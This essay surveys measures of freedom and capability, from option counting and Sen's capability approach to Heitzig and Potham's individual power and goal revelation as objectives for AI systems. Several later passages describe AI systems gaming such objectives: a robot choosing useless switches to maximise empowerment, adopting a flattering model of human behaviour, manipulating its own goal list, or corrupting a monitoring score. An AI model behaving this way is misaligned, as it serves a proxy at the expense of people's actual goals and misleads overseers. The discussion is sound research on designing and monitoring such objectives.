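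When options are independent, nobody's best strategy depends on anyone else's, so the equilibrium makes no difference and the score factorises like *K*. For the shared storm, the essay's formula gives 4 instead of 5, because it multiplies individual chances even when success is correlated. The score is the total itself, not its logarithm, so like the raw count it is superadditive over strangers. The essay presents the product as a protection against domination, since a combination scores zero if anyone in it is sure to fail. But the other combinations still count, so the total is 9 whether Ana can attain nine goals and Ben only one, or each can attain three. The essay concedes that nobody could compute the score for a real society, because the game has effectively infinite combinations and billions of players.

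Information theory provides another joint measure. Empowerment is the capacity, in bits, of the channel from a person's actions to later states of the world. Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv extend it to two agents in *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents* by treating them as senders who share a channel. They define a joint capacity for agents who can coordinate their actions, and a total capacity for agents who act independently.

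If actions always have the intended result and no two profiles look alike, the joint capacity is the logarithm of the number of jointly achievable outcomes. With two cars, both capacities are log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. With one car, the joint capacity is log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits. If Ana and Ben cannot coordinate and a disagreement leaves the car in the garage, the total capacity falls to about 2.64 bits, because some of their travel choices conflict. This measure can therefore also show how much they gain from coordinating.

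In a large sample of channels with two actions per agent and four outcomes, Capdepuy and colleagues found that coordination never more than doubled the capacity. They also proved that coordinating through a shared signal adds nothing once one subtracts the information already in the signal. They study how artificial agents organise themselves, not how to judge a society. An earlier paper of theirs, *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour*, explores empowerment as a drive towards complex collective behaviour.

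### Trivial variants

The number of options depends on how we describe them. Suppose one village has a single bus route, to town, and another has routes to town, the coast and the lake. If we count each of 60 possible departure minutes as a separate option in the first village but ignore departure times in the second, the first has 60 options and the second has 3. Taking logarithms turns these counts into 5.9 and 1.6 bits, but the first village still ranks higher.

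The obvious reply is to describe all options equally finely, but this requires knowing when two descriptions are equally fine. If we split every destination in both villages into 60 departure times, each person's count rises by the same factor. Everyone gains the same number of bits, so the comparison between the villages doesn't change. Steiner's index doesn't change either, because the number of actions a person is free to perform and the number they are not free to perform both multiply by 60. Equal fineness is clear enough for minutes, but much less clear when we compare a choice of career with a choice of breakfast.

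Counting options doesn't work when they vary continuously, because even a small budget allows infinitely many bundles of goods. According to the survey, Pattanaik and Xu later proposed axioms for this case, and ranking sets by volume satisfies them. Volumes of independent sets multiply just as counts do, so their logarithms still add.

Volume settles how finely to describe the options by measuring quantities of goods, but it can give strange results. If Ana can spend her income on bread and perfume, the bundles she can afford form a triangle whose area is her income squared, divided by twice the product of the prices. Doubling either price halves the area. By this measure, a rise in the price of perfume would reduce her freedom as much as the same percentage rise in the price of bread, even if she has never wanted perfume.

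### Options that nobody wants

Amartya Sen argued against the principle of no choice with the example of his journey home from the office. He compared being allowed only to hop home on one leg with being allowed only to walk. The principle treats these menus as equal because each has one option. Sen found it absurd to say that they give him the same effective freedom, because he would much rather walk. The expansion axiom has the same problem, since permission to hop adds little for someone who can already walk. Gekker and Piggins (2009), in *Evaluating Opportunities When People are Uncertainty Averse*, reject that axiom because people who don't know how good an extra option is may not want it.

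One reply distinguishes the amount of freedom from its value. On this account, permission to hop gives Sen more freedom, but the extra freedom is worth nothing to him. This defends the count as a measure of freedom but not as a social objective, which has to reflect what is worth having.

Jones and Sugden tried to keep worthless options out of the measure. They call an option significant if some reasonable person in the chooser's position would strictly prefer it to everything else on the menu. Adding a significant option should then increase freedom, and adding an insignificant one should leave it unchanged. Both principles are plausible, but Jones and Sugden showed that they contradict the principle of no choice. Sen's example is enough to prove it, if every reasonable person would rather walk:

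- Walking is significant, so {hop, walk} is better than {hop}.
- By the principle of no choice, {hop} is as good as {walk}.
- Hopping is insignificant when one can walk, so {walk} is as good as {hop, walk}.

Together these imply that {hop, walk} is better than itself. *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* uses a variation of this argument against the view that facing a set of options can have intrinsic value because of the freedom of choice it offers.

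Pattanaik and Xu later studied two rules that respond differently to the conflict. The simpler rule counts only the options that some reasonable person would consider best on the menu. It keeps the principle of no choice, so it counts one option in each of {hop}, {walk} and {hop, walk} and ranks the three menus equally. This might be right if choice matters because it exercises a person's judgement, since nobody has to think hard about whether to hop or walk. Robert Sugden similarly objected to rewarding every significant addition, because a new option that is obviously the best can make a difficult choice easy. But a society has surely improved if people who could only hop can now walk, and this rule doesn't count that as an improvement.

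When comparing two menus, the other rule also ignores an option if every reasonable person would prefer something on the opposing menu. It ranks {walk} above {hop}, as Sen wants, and treats {walk} and {hop, walk} as equal. But it violates the principle of no choice, and it doesn't give each menu a fixed count, because hopping counts for one when we compare {hop} with a similar menu and for nothing when we compare it with {walk}. Only the simpler rule extends directly to several people. If Ana has *m* options that a reasonable person might consider best and Ben has *n*, they have *mn* combinations of these, and the logarithm is additive as before.

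Weighting options is a more gradual solution than excluding them. The survey reports a result by Nicolas Gravel, Jean-François Laslier and Alain Trannoy for the case where everyone ranks menus the same way and only a limited number of people can have each option. They assume that adding options always increases freedom, and that reallocating options among people cannot increase everyone's freedom. It follows that the ranking of menus must agree with the sum of some set of weights, one for each option. If we score a profile by multiplying the weights of its options, the total for independent sets is again a product. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so walking could have a much larger weight than hopping.

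Preferences can also replace size entirely in the measure. Keiding (2018), in *Capabilities and Nontrivial Indices of Health-Related Quality of Life*, considers how to assign an index to a person's capability set. One of his axioms requires every such set to contain a single combination of activities that is exactly as good as the whole set. Together with other conditions closer to standard assumptions about health measures, this reduces the index to the utility of the best combination, so the rest of the set doesn't matter. His alternative is in effect Kreps's average over possible tastes, which measures how useful a set is likely to be instead of how large it is.

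Some additional options are harmful. Bervoets (2006), in *Freedom of Choice in a Social Context*, describes someone who walks in a forest every weekend until a new law allows his neighbours to hunt there. He may now stay at home for fear of being shot, although nobody has forbidden him to walk. If we treat the neighbours as one person, the law raises the number of combinations of actions from two to four, since he can walk or stay home and they can now hunt or not. Counting attainable combinations of goals, with a quiet walk as one of his, describes the situation slightly better, because he can't have a quiet walk while they hunt. But that number still rises, from two to three.

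Bervoets also starts from the combinations of everyone's options, but he ranks them from one person's point of view, by quality rather than number. One of his criteria uses the best outcome that could occur for that person, and the other uses the best outcome the person can guarantee. The new law leaves the walker's best possible outcome unchanged, since the neighbours might not hunt, but it lowers the best he can guarantee from a quiet walk to a day at home. The count might still correctly show that the neighbours have gained more than he has lost, but it doesn't measure how bad his loss is.

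### Similar options

If Ana can take a red bus or a blue bus to town, she has two options but hardly more freedom than if she had one. A choice between going to town and going to the coast would give her much more. According to the survey, making this precise requires a definition of how dissimilar options are. In *The nature and measurement of freedom*, Suppes builds the idea of freedom from diversity, individual autonomy and uncertainty.

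Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe proposed a general measure in *A Theory of Diversity* (2002). They give weights to attributes and value a set by the total weight of the attributes that at least one of its members has. An attribute counts once, however many members share it. Suppose reaching each destination has a weight of 0.9 and travelling in each vehicle has a weight of 0.1. A set containing one trip is then worth 1, and adding a trip to the same destination in a different vehicle raises its value to 1.1.

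| Ana's menu | Attributes | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Red bus to town | town, red bus | 1.0 |
| Red or blue bus to town | town, red bus, blue bus | 1.1 |
| Red bus to town or train to the coast | town, coast, red bus, train | 2.0 |

The second bus adds 0.1 and the train adds 1. Trivial variants also add little to the measure, because a departure one minute later has almost no new attributes.

We can extend this measure to independent people by pairing each attribute of Ana's options with each attribute of Ben's and multiplying their weights. For example, the pair (town, coast) has a weight of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A joint set realises a pair of attributes exactly when Ana's menu realises hers and Ben's realises his, so the diversity of the joint set is the product of the individual diversities. If each has only the two buses to town, the joint set has a diversity of 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21, compared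 with a raw count of 4. The logarithm of this product is also the sum of the individual logarithms, so the earlier argument for the logarithm does not depend on giving every option the same weight.

Attributes can also belong to a profile as a whole. Ana and Ben may care about spending the day together, which would not appear on any list of Ana's own destinations. If we give "together" its own weight, the joint diversity no longer factorises, even when they have two cars. This is reasonable, because the case for additivity was that strangers should gain nothing from being counted as a pair, and that doesn't apply to Ana and Ben, who know each other.

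The drawback is that somebody has to choose the attributes and their weights. Pure counting avoided judgements about which options matter, which for some supporters was its main attraction. With the weights above, if Ana has the red bus to town and the train to the coast, closing the railway halves the diversity of her menu, from 2.0 to 1.0. If an official instead counted town and coast as one attribute, "a day out", with a weight of 0.9, her menu would score 1.1 before the closure and 1.0 after it.

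## Scoring each person's capabilities separately

Someone has to decide whether town and the coast count as two kinds of outing or one. Amartya Sen leaves such decisions to public debate among the people concerned. He also looks at the set of lives open to Ana and to Ben separately, rather than the set of profiles they can reach together. Heitzig and Potham turn this view into a formula, but they leave out the public debate and treat all of a person's possible goals alike.

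### Functionings and capability sets

Sen introduced the idea of capabilities in a 1979 lecture. A functioning is something a person manages to do or be, such as being well nourished or getting to work. *Functionings and Capabilities* (Basu and López-Calva, 2002) uses the example of a bicycle to explain the difference between goods and functionings. Ana and Ben have the same good, a bicycle each, but Ben cannot use his legs, so only Ana can ride to work.

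Sen formalised this in 1985. A person can obtain any bundle of goods *x* from a set *X*. A function *c* lists the bundle's characteristics, such as how much transport or nutrition it provides. The person then chooses a way *f* of using these characteristics from a set *F* of ways open to them. The result is a list of functionings, and the capability set contains every list the person could achieve:

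*Q* = {*f*(*c*(*x*)), for some *x* in *X* and some *f* in *F*}.

Suppose Ana can afford either a bicycle or a term of evening classes. Her capability set has three members because she can commute by bicycle, race, or take the classes. Ben has the same income and faces the same prices, so his *X* is the same, but his *F* is smaller because he cannot ride a bicycle. His set has two members, which are taking the classes and having a bicycle without riding it.

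A capability set also contains lives that the person doesn't choose. Sen compares someone who fasts with someone who starves. They may be equally malnourished, but the person fasting could have eaten. Basu and López-Calva conclude that a full assessment needs both the set and the life the person chose from it.

They also report an argument by Sen and James Foster that choosing is itself a functioning. If so, fasting and starving already differ as achievements, and anyone who cares about achievements has to care about capability too. The welfarist similarly counted Ana's enjoyment of having a car, but Foster and Sen's argument doesn't depend on whether she enjoys having it. Basu and López-Calva point out that choosing differs in kind from being well fed because it depends on which other functionings were available, so it can't simply be added to the list as another number.

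### Why not utility or resources?

One of Sen's objections to maximising the sum of utilities is that it favours people who turn money into utility efficiently. Suppose Ana gets a utility of 2√*m* from *m* pounds, while Ben, whose disability makes everything more expensive, gets √*m*. If they have £100 between them, the sum is highest when one more pound would add the same amount to either person's utility. Ana then gets £80 and Ben £20, although Ben needs more money to do the same things. Her utility is about 17.9 and his about 4.5.

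Giving priority to the person with less utility would correct this, but it wouldn't help in another of Sen's cases, where a disabled person is so cheerful or so devout that he has no less utility than others. Blackorby and his co-authors would discount Ben's contentment if he were uninformed or lacked autonomy, but the disabled person may be informed and autonomous. A welfarist would then have to accept that the disabled person has no special claim to a wheelchair, while Sen would still say that he lacks mobility.

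The philosopher John Rawls judged a society by the primary goods of its worst-off members instead of by utility. Primary goods are things useful for almost any plan of life, such as basic liberties, income and the social bases of self-respect. If Ana and Ben have the same income and liberties, this measure shows no difference between them. Sen objects that it values means instead of what people can do with them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen’s Capability Approach* adds that Rawls wanted to settle the principles of justice for the normal case first and turn to disability later, whereas Sen thinks such cases are far from abnormal.

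The same capability can also require different goods in different places. Adam Smith observed that the Greeks and Romans lived comfortably without linen, but a day-labourer in the Europe of his time would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. Sen concluded that poverty is relative when we measure it in goods and absolute when we measure it in capabilities.

Ronald Dworkin preferred to equalise resources because this makes people responsible for their own plans, and Basu and López-Calva accept that the capability view has a paternalistic bias. Sen's approach is less open to this objection than a view that rewards only achievements, since it does not score people lower for choosing to fast, but somebody still has to decide which functionings are valuable.

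### Who sets the weights?

Sen doesn't think counting options can replace this decision. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts the option of buying a tenth brand of washing powder with the option of voting. It also reports his example of a region that gets rid of malaria. The residents' capability improves because the lives open to them are better, but the number of options doesn't increase, since they can no longer choose to live with malaria.

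The philosopher Martha Nussbaum derives a list of central capabilities from human dignity. Sen declines to provide such a list because he thinks it would leave too little room for democracy and the values people may come to have. He expects public reasoning to produce only partial agreement, but thinks this is often enough. For example, if four people value a unit of literacy at 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5 of a unit of health, they all prefer one unit of literacy and two of health to two of literacy and one of health. Measured in units of health, the two options score 2.5 and 2 for the person who values literacy most, and 2.2 and 1.4 for the person who values it least.

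Like Samuelson's criterion, Sen's method cannot rank some other options. Three units of literacy, for example, are worth 1.5 units of health to the first person but only 0.6 to the last, so the method does not rank them against one unit of health. An incomplete ranking is acceptable in a debate about poverty, where people may agree that everyone urgently needs basic nutrition, shelter and schooling, but it is less helpful to someone who has to choose between all available policies.

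One response is to assume a complete index. Basu and López-Calva describe a model by Carmen Herrero in which every person's capability set has a number that never falls when the set grows. Herrero takes this number as given. Heitzig and Potham try to derive one from axioms.

### The probability of attaining a goal

Heitzig and Potham designed their score as part of an objective for AI systems that do not know what people want. In assistance games, a better-known approach, the system learns a person's utility function by interacting with them. Heitzig and Potham want to avoid this because people's goals change and nobody can reliably identify them from behaviour. They also avoid Sen's question about which functionings matter, since they think it is difficult to compile a list of fundamental capabilities. Their system considers every goal on a long list of those a person might have.

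A goal is a set of states of the world. "Being at the coast", for example, contains every state in which Ana is at the coast. Every state must belong to at least one goal on the list. The system also needs a model of how the world responds to actions and a model of how each person would behave if they had a given goal.

The goal-attainment capability *C* is the probability that the person attains a goal, discounted for delay. It equals 1 if the current state already attains the goal and 0 if events have ended without attaining it. Otherwise,

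*C*(now) = *γ* × expected value of *C*(next step),

where the discount factor *γ* is between 0 and 1.

Suppose Ana wants to reach the coast, which is an hour away. Her car starts with probability 0.8. If it fails, she can try once more an hour later, with the same chance. With *γ* = 0.9, *C* is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 before the second attempt. Before the first, it is 0.9 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.72), or about 0.85. This is lower than her 0.96 chance of ever getting there because of the discount for each hour that passes.

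Heitzig and Potham derive the general shape of this formula from six conditions. *C* depends only on the probabilities of what will happen, it is zero only for goals the person has no chance of attaining, and it is below 1 until they attain the goal. Its current value depends only on the distribution of its values at the next step, and rises with them. An outcome that two prospects share with the same probability doesn't affect which of them ranks higher. This last condition resembles the independence axiom in Harsanyi's theorem and likewise leads to an expected value, but only of some increasing function of *C*. The conditions don't determine which function, so Heitzig and Potham choose the simplest one, which they describe as a pragmatic choice.

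*C* therefore takes Ana's mistakes into account. A goal she could reach but would usually fail to reach has a low *C*.

### Seven axioms for individual power

Individual power combines the values of *C* for all of a person's possible goals into one number. Heitzig and Potham propose seven axioms:

- I1, neutrality: only the values of *C* matter, not which goals have them.
- I2, monotonicity: power varies continuously with every *C* and rises when any of them rises.
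- I3, independence: if a goal has the same *C* in two situations, that shared value doesn't affect which situation gives more power.
- I4, unreachable goals: adding a goal with *C* = 0 to the list changes nothing.
- I5, reliability preference: shifting some *C* from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power.
- I6, delay invariance: multiplying every *C* in two situations by the same factor below 1 doesn't change which situation gives more power.
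- I7, composition additivity: if a person's situation consists of two games that do not interact, and each goal combines a goal from one with a goal from the other, the person's power is the sum of their power in the two games.

Together they imply that

*I* = log₂ Σ *C*^*ζ*, with *ζ* > 1,

where the sum runs over all of the person's possible goals.

The first four axioms reduce power to an increasing function of Σ *f*(*C*), for some increasing *f* with *f*(0) = 0. The reliability axiom then requires *f* to be strictly convex, so that it gets steeper as *C* rises. Suppose *C* is 0.4 for one goal and 0.6 for another, and a shift changes these values to 0.2 and 0.8. The axiom requires power to rise. If *f*(*C*) = *C*, the sum stays at 1 and power doesn't change. If *f* is the square root, the sum falls. If *f* is the square, the sum rises from 0.52 to 0.68.

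Delay invariance excludes all convex functions except powers. Consider *f*(*C*) = *C* + *C*². One goal with a value of 1 scores 2, while two goals with values of 0.6 score 1.92 together. If we halve all the values, the single goal scores 0.75 and the two goals score 0.78, so the ranking reverses. With *f*(*C*) = *C*^*ζ*, halving all the values multiplies every sum by the same number, so the ranking stays the same. Heitzig and Potham show that the only other candidates are logarithms and negative powers, which are undefined at *C* = 0. Since *f* must be strictly convex, *ζ* is greater than 1.

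Power has to add up across independent games. In such games, the values of *C* for the goals multiply, and so do the sums of these values, as with Ana's and Ben's old cars. Power therefore has to be a logarithm of the sum, by the same argument as for the number of profiles.

This last step is exact only without discounting. If *γ* is 0.9 and each of two goals takes one hour, attaining both also takes one hour, so the combination has a *C* of 0.9 rather than the product 0.81. With discounting, the score is therefore only approximately additive, but the error is small if *γ* is close to 1. For two sure goals that each take one step, the error is about 0.03 bits when *γ* is 0.99 and *ζ* is 2.

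Neutrality is the axiom that Sen would reject. If Ana can choose between ten brands of washing powder, she has log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. If she can vote for either of two parties, she has 1 bit. A system that can secure only one of these choices for her would secure the choice of washing powder. Heitzig and Potham mention that neutrality could be weakened by having the system learn how probable each goal is and replace the plain sum with an expected value. But this would weight goals by how likely Ana is to have them, whereas Sen cares about how much reason she has to value them.

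### Four goals

Suppose four outcomes are possible, each outcome is one of Ana's goals, and we ignore discounting. The table compares three situations.

| Situation | *ζ* = 1 | *ζ* = 2 | *ζ* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| She can attain any of the four for sure | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| The same outcome happens whatever she does | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each outcome has probability 1/4 whatever she does | 0 | −2 bits | −4 bits |

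In the third row, at *ζ* = 2, the sum is 4 × (1/4)² = 1/4, and its logarithm is −2. Heitzig and Potham suggest thinking of a contest between Ana and nature in which Ana has all the power in the first row, neither has any in the second, and nature has all of it in the third. By symmetry, the third score should be as far below zero as the first is above it, which holds only when *ζ* is 2.

But the symmetry depends on leaving the starting state out of the goals, which their general model doesn't allow because every state has to attain some goal. If being where she is now counts as a fifth goal, every sum rises by 1. The four sure goals then give log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, and the four random ones give log₂ 1.25, or about 0.32. Requiring every state to attain some goal also means that no score can fall below zero. Heitzig and Potham also favour *ζ* = 2 because it simplifies some of the mathematics,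 but the axioms require only that *ζ* is greater than 1. The choice matters because 2^*ζ* goals with even odds count as much as one sure goal, which means four goals at *ζ* = 2 and eight at *ζ* = 3.

### Empowerment

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment, which Capdepuy and colleagues extended to two agents. Empowerment is the channel capacity from a sequence of actions to the state at the end of the sequence. To calculate it, one finds the probability distribution over action sequences that makes the final state most informative about which actions led to it. The definition does not refer to goals.

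Empowerment is also 2 bits in the first row of the table, but it is 0 in the other two rows because the outcome there carries no information about what Ana did. The two measures can also differ when she has some control. Suppose a driverless taxi takes her to the destination she asks for, town or coast, with probability 0.9, and to the other with probability 0.1. Her individual power is log₂ 1.8 (about 0.85 bits) at *ζ* = 1 and about 0.70 bits at *ζ* = 2, while her empowerment is about 0.53 bits.

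Heitzig and Potham prove that at *ζ* = 1 individual power is never lower than empowerment if every outcome is a goal and the person is fully rational. For larger *ζ*, they prove a weaker bound that subtracts a penalty for outcomes that remain random once the action is known. Neither bound holds for people who make mistakes, because mistakes reduce individual power but not empowerment. For example, someone who faces *k* options might pick the one they intended with probability 10/(9 + *k*).

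| Options | Chance of picking the right one | Individual power at *ζ* = 2 | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.83 | 1.06 bits | 1.58 bits |
| 9 | 0.56 | 1.47 bits | 3.17 bits |
| 30 | 0.26 | 0.98 bits | 4.91 bits |

A system that maximised empowerment would offer as many options as possible, while one that maximised individual power would stop at nine options. Individual power can therefore fall when a menu grows, unlike the count of options or Kreps's value of a menu.

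### What an observer could learn

Jaime Ruiz-Serra, Tomáš Gavenčiak and Heitzig connect the two measures in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. They imagine an observer who knows that Ana has one of *N* goals, considers them equally likely and watches what happens. Goal revelation is the average number of bits the observer learns about which goal she pursued. It can't exceed log₂ *N*.

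They prove a chain of inequalities:

floor ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment.

Directed information measures how much of the variation in Ana's actual behaviour affects the course of events. The version of empowerment used here lets her respond to events as they unfold and counts her influence on the whole course of events instead of only on the final state.

The floor depends on individual power. Suppose no two goals can both come about and Ana has attained none of them at the start. An observer can then guess that she wanted whichever goal she attained. On average, this guess is right with a probability of at least 2^*I*/*N*, so it is wrong with a probability of at most *e* = 1 − 2^*I*/*N*. A standard result in information theory, Fano's inequality, limits how uncertain the observer can still be, which gives

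floor = log₂ *N* − *h*(*e*) − *e* log₂(*N* − 1),

where *h*(*e*) is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event with probability *e*. The floor is zero if *e* is at least (*N* − 1)/*N*, the error rate of a random guess. In the taxi example at *ζ* = 1, *e* is 0.1 and all four quantities in the chain equal 0.53 bits. At *ζ* = 2 the floor falls to about 0.30.

When individual power rises, the floor rises too. The floor reaches log₂ *N* when Ana can attain every goal with certainty. Two examples by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that the reverse inferences fail.

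In the first, a person stands in a hall with four rooms and a board of seven switches. Entering each room is one of their goals, and no goal depends on the switches. A robot can either make the switches work and block the rooms, or open the rooms and freeze the switches. The person has three steps. With the switches, they can flip one of the seven or wait at each step, which gives 8³ = 512 distinguishable courses of events and an empowerment of 9 bits. With the rooms, they can enter one of the four at one of the three steps, or enter none, which gives 13 courses and about 3.7 bits. A robot that maximises empowerment therefore chooses the switches, although the person can then attain none of their goals and their behaviour reveals nothing about which goal they have. With the rooms, they can attain any of the goals, and goal revelation is 2 bits. Adding switches or steps increases the preference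 for the switches without limit.

In the second example, an interface with two goals delivers the intended one with probability 0.9 and otherwise fails in a way that doesn't depend on the goal. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If someone swaps the connections, so that pursuing either goal delivers the other, goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits because an observer who knows about the swap learns just as much as before. But the person never gets what they want, and the floor falls from 0.53 to 0. The example assumes that the person doesn't adapt. If they learned about the swap and pursued the other goal, their chance of success would return to 0.9.

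These examples are deliberately extreme, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, a fully rational person had eight actions that led to five possible outcomes with random probabilities, and each outcome was a goal. The inequalities held in all 50,000 states, as the theorem requires. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation was 0.497 bits, the floor was 0.274 bits, and individual power at *ζ* = 1 was 1.228 bits.

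They also compared how the measures ranked the 50 states of each environment, using a coefficient that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Measures compared | Rank agreement | Same best state |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment and goal revelation | 0.751 | 57.8% |
| Goal revelation and the floor | 0.619 | 41.8% |
| Empowerment and the floor | 0.581 | not reported |

The floor ranks these states in the same order as individual power. The measures are close substitutes in these environments. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues stress that they agree on the best state only about half the time, but two unrelated rankings of 50 states would agree on it only 2% of the time. The state with the highest floor was on average at the 96th percentile for goal revelation. Agreement fell as the number of actions and outcomes grew. The environments contain neither useless switches nor swapped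 connections, so we can't tell from the simulation how often such failures would occur in practice.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also give a lower bound on goal revelation for systems already in use. It is calculated from two averages that an operator could estimate from records: how often people attain the goal they pursue, and how many goals on the list each interaction attains, intended or not. With four goals, a success rate of 0.9 and one goal attained per interaction on average, the bound is about 1.37 bits. The operator would need to know which goal each person was pursuing. A positive bound doesn't prove success, because a system that always delivered the wrong goal would score about 0.42 bits in the same example. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend the bound for monitoring only, since rewarding a system for its score would corrupt the measurement. They don't claim that empowerment,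 goal revelation or individual power is a safe objective on its own.

### The list of goals and the model of behaviour

Individual power depends on the list of possible goals. Heitzig and Potham warn that this list can be manipulated, and that designers may get it wrong by splitting some goals into many more variants than others or by making some much broader than others. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that a robot could manipulate the choice of its own list.

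As a remedy, Heitzig and Potham consider treating every state as a goal, so that nobody has to draw up a separate list. If events branch like a tree and people pursue distant states one step at a time, individual power follows from a simple recursion:

2^*I*(now) = 1 + *γ*^*ζ* Σ Pr(next state)^*ζ* × 2^*I*(next state).

The 1 stands for the current state, which the person has already reached. The sum runs over the possible next states, and each probability is the chance of reaching that state when the person tries to.

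Suppose Ana can go from home to town or to the coast, and from town to a cinema or a café. If she always succeeds and we ignore discounting, the cinema, the café and the coast each contribute 1. Town contributes 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, and home's total is 1 + 3 + 1 = 5, which is the number of states. Her power is therefore log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits.

This removes the separate list, but the score now depends on how the model divides the world into states. If the model treats each of the café's 60 tables as a separate state, town contributes 62 and home has a total of 64, so Ana's power rises to 6 bits although nothing in her life has changed. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) had themselves called single states "implausibly specific" as goals in complex environments, and expected a list of them to behave badly when someone refines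 the model.

The problem is less serious in a world with natural units. The 2025 paper reports a test on a small grid where a locked door separated a simulated person from part of the space. The robot didn't know where the person wanted to go, and its list of goals contained every open cell. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. Because the grid's cells served as natural units, the test doesn't show how well the method would work without them.

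The score also depends on the model of human behaviour, and Heitzig and Potham worry that a system could end up with a convenient but inaccurate model that makes people seem more powerful than they are. In the menu example, suppose the system assumes that people pick the right one of *k* options with probability 100/(99 + *k*), when the true probability is 10/(9 + *k*). It will offer 99 options and calculate a score of about 4.7 bits, but the actual score will be about −0.2. Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to find such faults before anyone relies on the approach. The model must also predict other people's behaviour, such as Ben's use of the shared car. Basu and López-Calva note that capability sets also raise special problems when several people make choices.

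## When one person's options depend on what others do

In 1987 the economist Kaushik Basu objected that a person's options usually depend on what others choose. An individual's capability set or option set is then not well defined until we know those choices. If he is right, separate scores for Ana and Ben may be a poor substitute for describing what they can achieve together.

### Basu's objection

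Basu and López-Calva use the textbook model of a market to illustrate the problem. Suppose Ana and Ben have 10 loaves and 10 bottles of wine between them, everything costs £1, and each of them owns goods worth £10. In the model, Ana can choose any bundle that costs up to £10, such as 9 loaves and 1 bottle. But if they trade until each has 5 loaves and 5 bottles, only 5 loaves are left for Ana once Ben has taken his, so she cannot have 9. Basu and López-Calva call her belief that she could choose such a bundle "in a sense, illusory".

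They add that we could then enlarge people's option sets without changing anything that matters. Suppose Ben ranks bundles by multiplying loaves by bottles, so 5 of each scores 25. Someone offers him 2 loaves and 10 bottles for £10 instead of £12. He declines, because that bundle scores only 20. His option set has grown, but he and Ana have the same goods as before. The new option would take all the wine, including Ana's 5 bottles, which weakens the reply that an unwanted option is still an option.

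Basu and López-Calva allow that such options can be real. In one of their examples, a party has a hundred guests and ten chairs, and one chair stays empty because the guests prefer to stand. It seems right to say that each of them is free to sit. In the other, a train compartment has a hundred passengers and ten seats, and one seat stays empty because the many passengers who would like to sit are too polite to take it. It seems wrong to say that everyone there is free to sit. The difference lies in what people want, since the joint feasible set is the same in both places and contains every combination in which at most ten people sit.

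Some measures can reflect this difference. In Heitzig and Potham's score, a guest has a high probability of reaching the goal of sitting, while a polite passenger, who would stay standing, has a low probability. A sum theorist can also distinguish the train from the party, because an eleventh seat would raise the highest possible total utility only on the train.

A person's options can depend on other people's incomes as well as their choices. Basu and López-Calva describe a model by Atkinson in which workers earn more if they can cycle to a neighbouring village. Suppose daily earnings range evenly from £10 to £30, a bicycle raises anyone's earnings by half, and supplying one costs £4 a day. Even the poorest worker would gain £5, so it is efficient for everyone to have one. But a monopolist who has to charge everyone the same price makes the most profit at £9.50 a day, which is too much for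 a bicycle to be worth buying for anyone who earns less than £19. If the top of the range rises to £40, the most profitable price rises to £12 and that threshold rises to £24. A worker who earns £20 has then lost an option, although nothing about that worker has changed. Ana's own score can reflect a loss like this, but it doesn't show what caused the loss.

One reply to Basu is to describe the situation as a game form. As he and López-Calva note, a person's strategies in a game do not depend on what others choose. For example, a passenger can always try to sit down, whatever other passengers do. Comim, Anand and Fennell report in *Social Choice, Agency, Inclusiveness and Capabilities* that Wulf Gaertner uses generalised game forms to account for how people's actions depend on each other.

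But a person's strategy does not determine the outcome alone. Ana can name the coast as her destination whether the couple have one car or two, but with one car Ben may prevent her from getting there. A capability set is meant to describe the lives open to her, and her list of strategies, though well defined, does not do that. Basu and López-Calva accept that this problem makes capabilities much harder to use, and that for now it may force economists to judge societies by what people actually achieve, as the United Nations' Human Development Index does. Doing so would lose Sen's distinction between fasting and starving. A less drastic response is to ask which outcomes each person can guarantee through their choice of strategy.

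### Bounds on the number of joint outcomes

Guaranteed options and individual options limit the joint feasible set from below and above. Let *g*₁, …, *gₙ* be the numbers of options that each of *n* people can guarantee, let *a*₁, …, *aₙ* be the sizes of their individual option sets, and let *s* be the number of jointly achievable profiles. Then

*g*₁ × *g*₂ × … × *gₙ* ≤ *s* ≤ *a*₁ × *a*₂ × … × *aₙ*.

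The upper bound follows from the definition of an individual option set. Every feasible profile contains one entry from each person's set, so there cannot be more feasible profiles than ways to choose one entry from each set.

For the lower bound, suppose each person picks one guaranteed option and uses the strategy that secures it. Each strategy works whatever the other person does, so when Ana and Ben both use theirs, the result is a feasible profile that contains both options. Different combinations of guaranteed options lead to different profiles, so there are at least as many feasible profiles as combinations.

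| Situation | Product of guaranteed options | Joint outcomes | Product of individual options |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car each | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Two cars, Ana has both keys | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| One car, Ana has the keys | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| One car, which stays in the garage if they disagree | 1 | 7 | 9 |
| They must travel together, and either can refuse | 1 | 3 | 9 |

When options are independent, the number of joint outcomes equals the upper bound. The lower bound can still be smaller, as when Ana has the keys to both cars.

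The last two rows show why separate lists for each person cannot replace the joint set. In both rows, Ana and Ben each have three individual options and can each guarantee only staying home. Someone who knew only what each person could do and could guarantee would be unable to tell whether the couple had seven joint outcomes or three.

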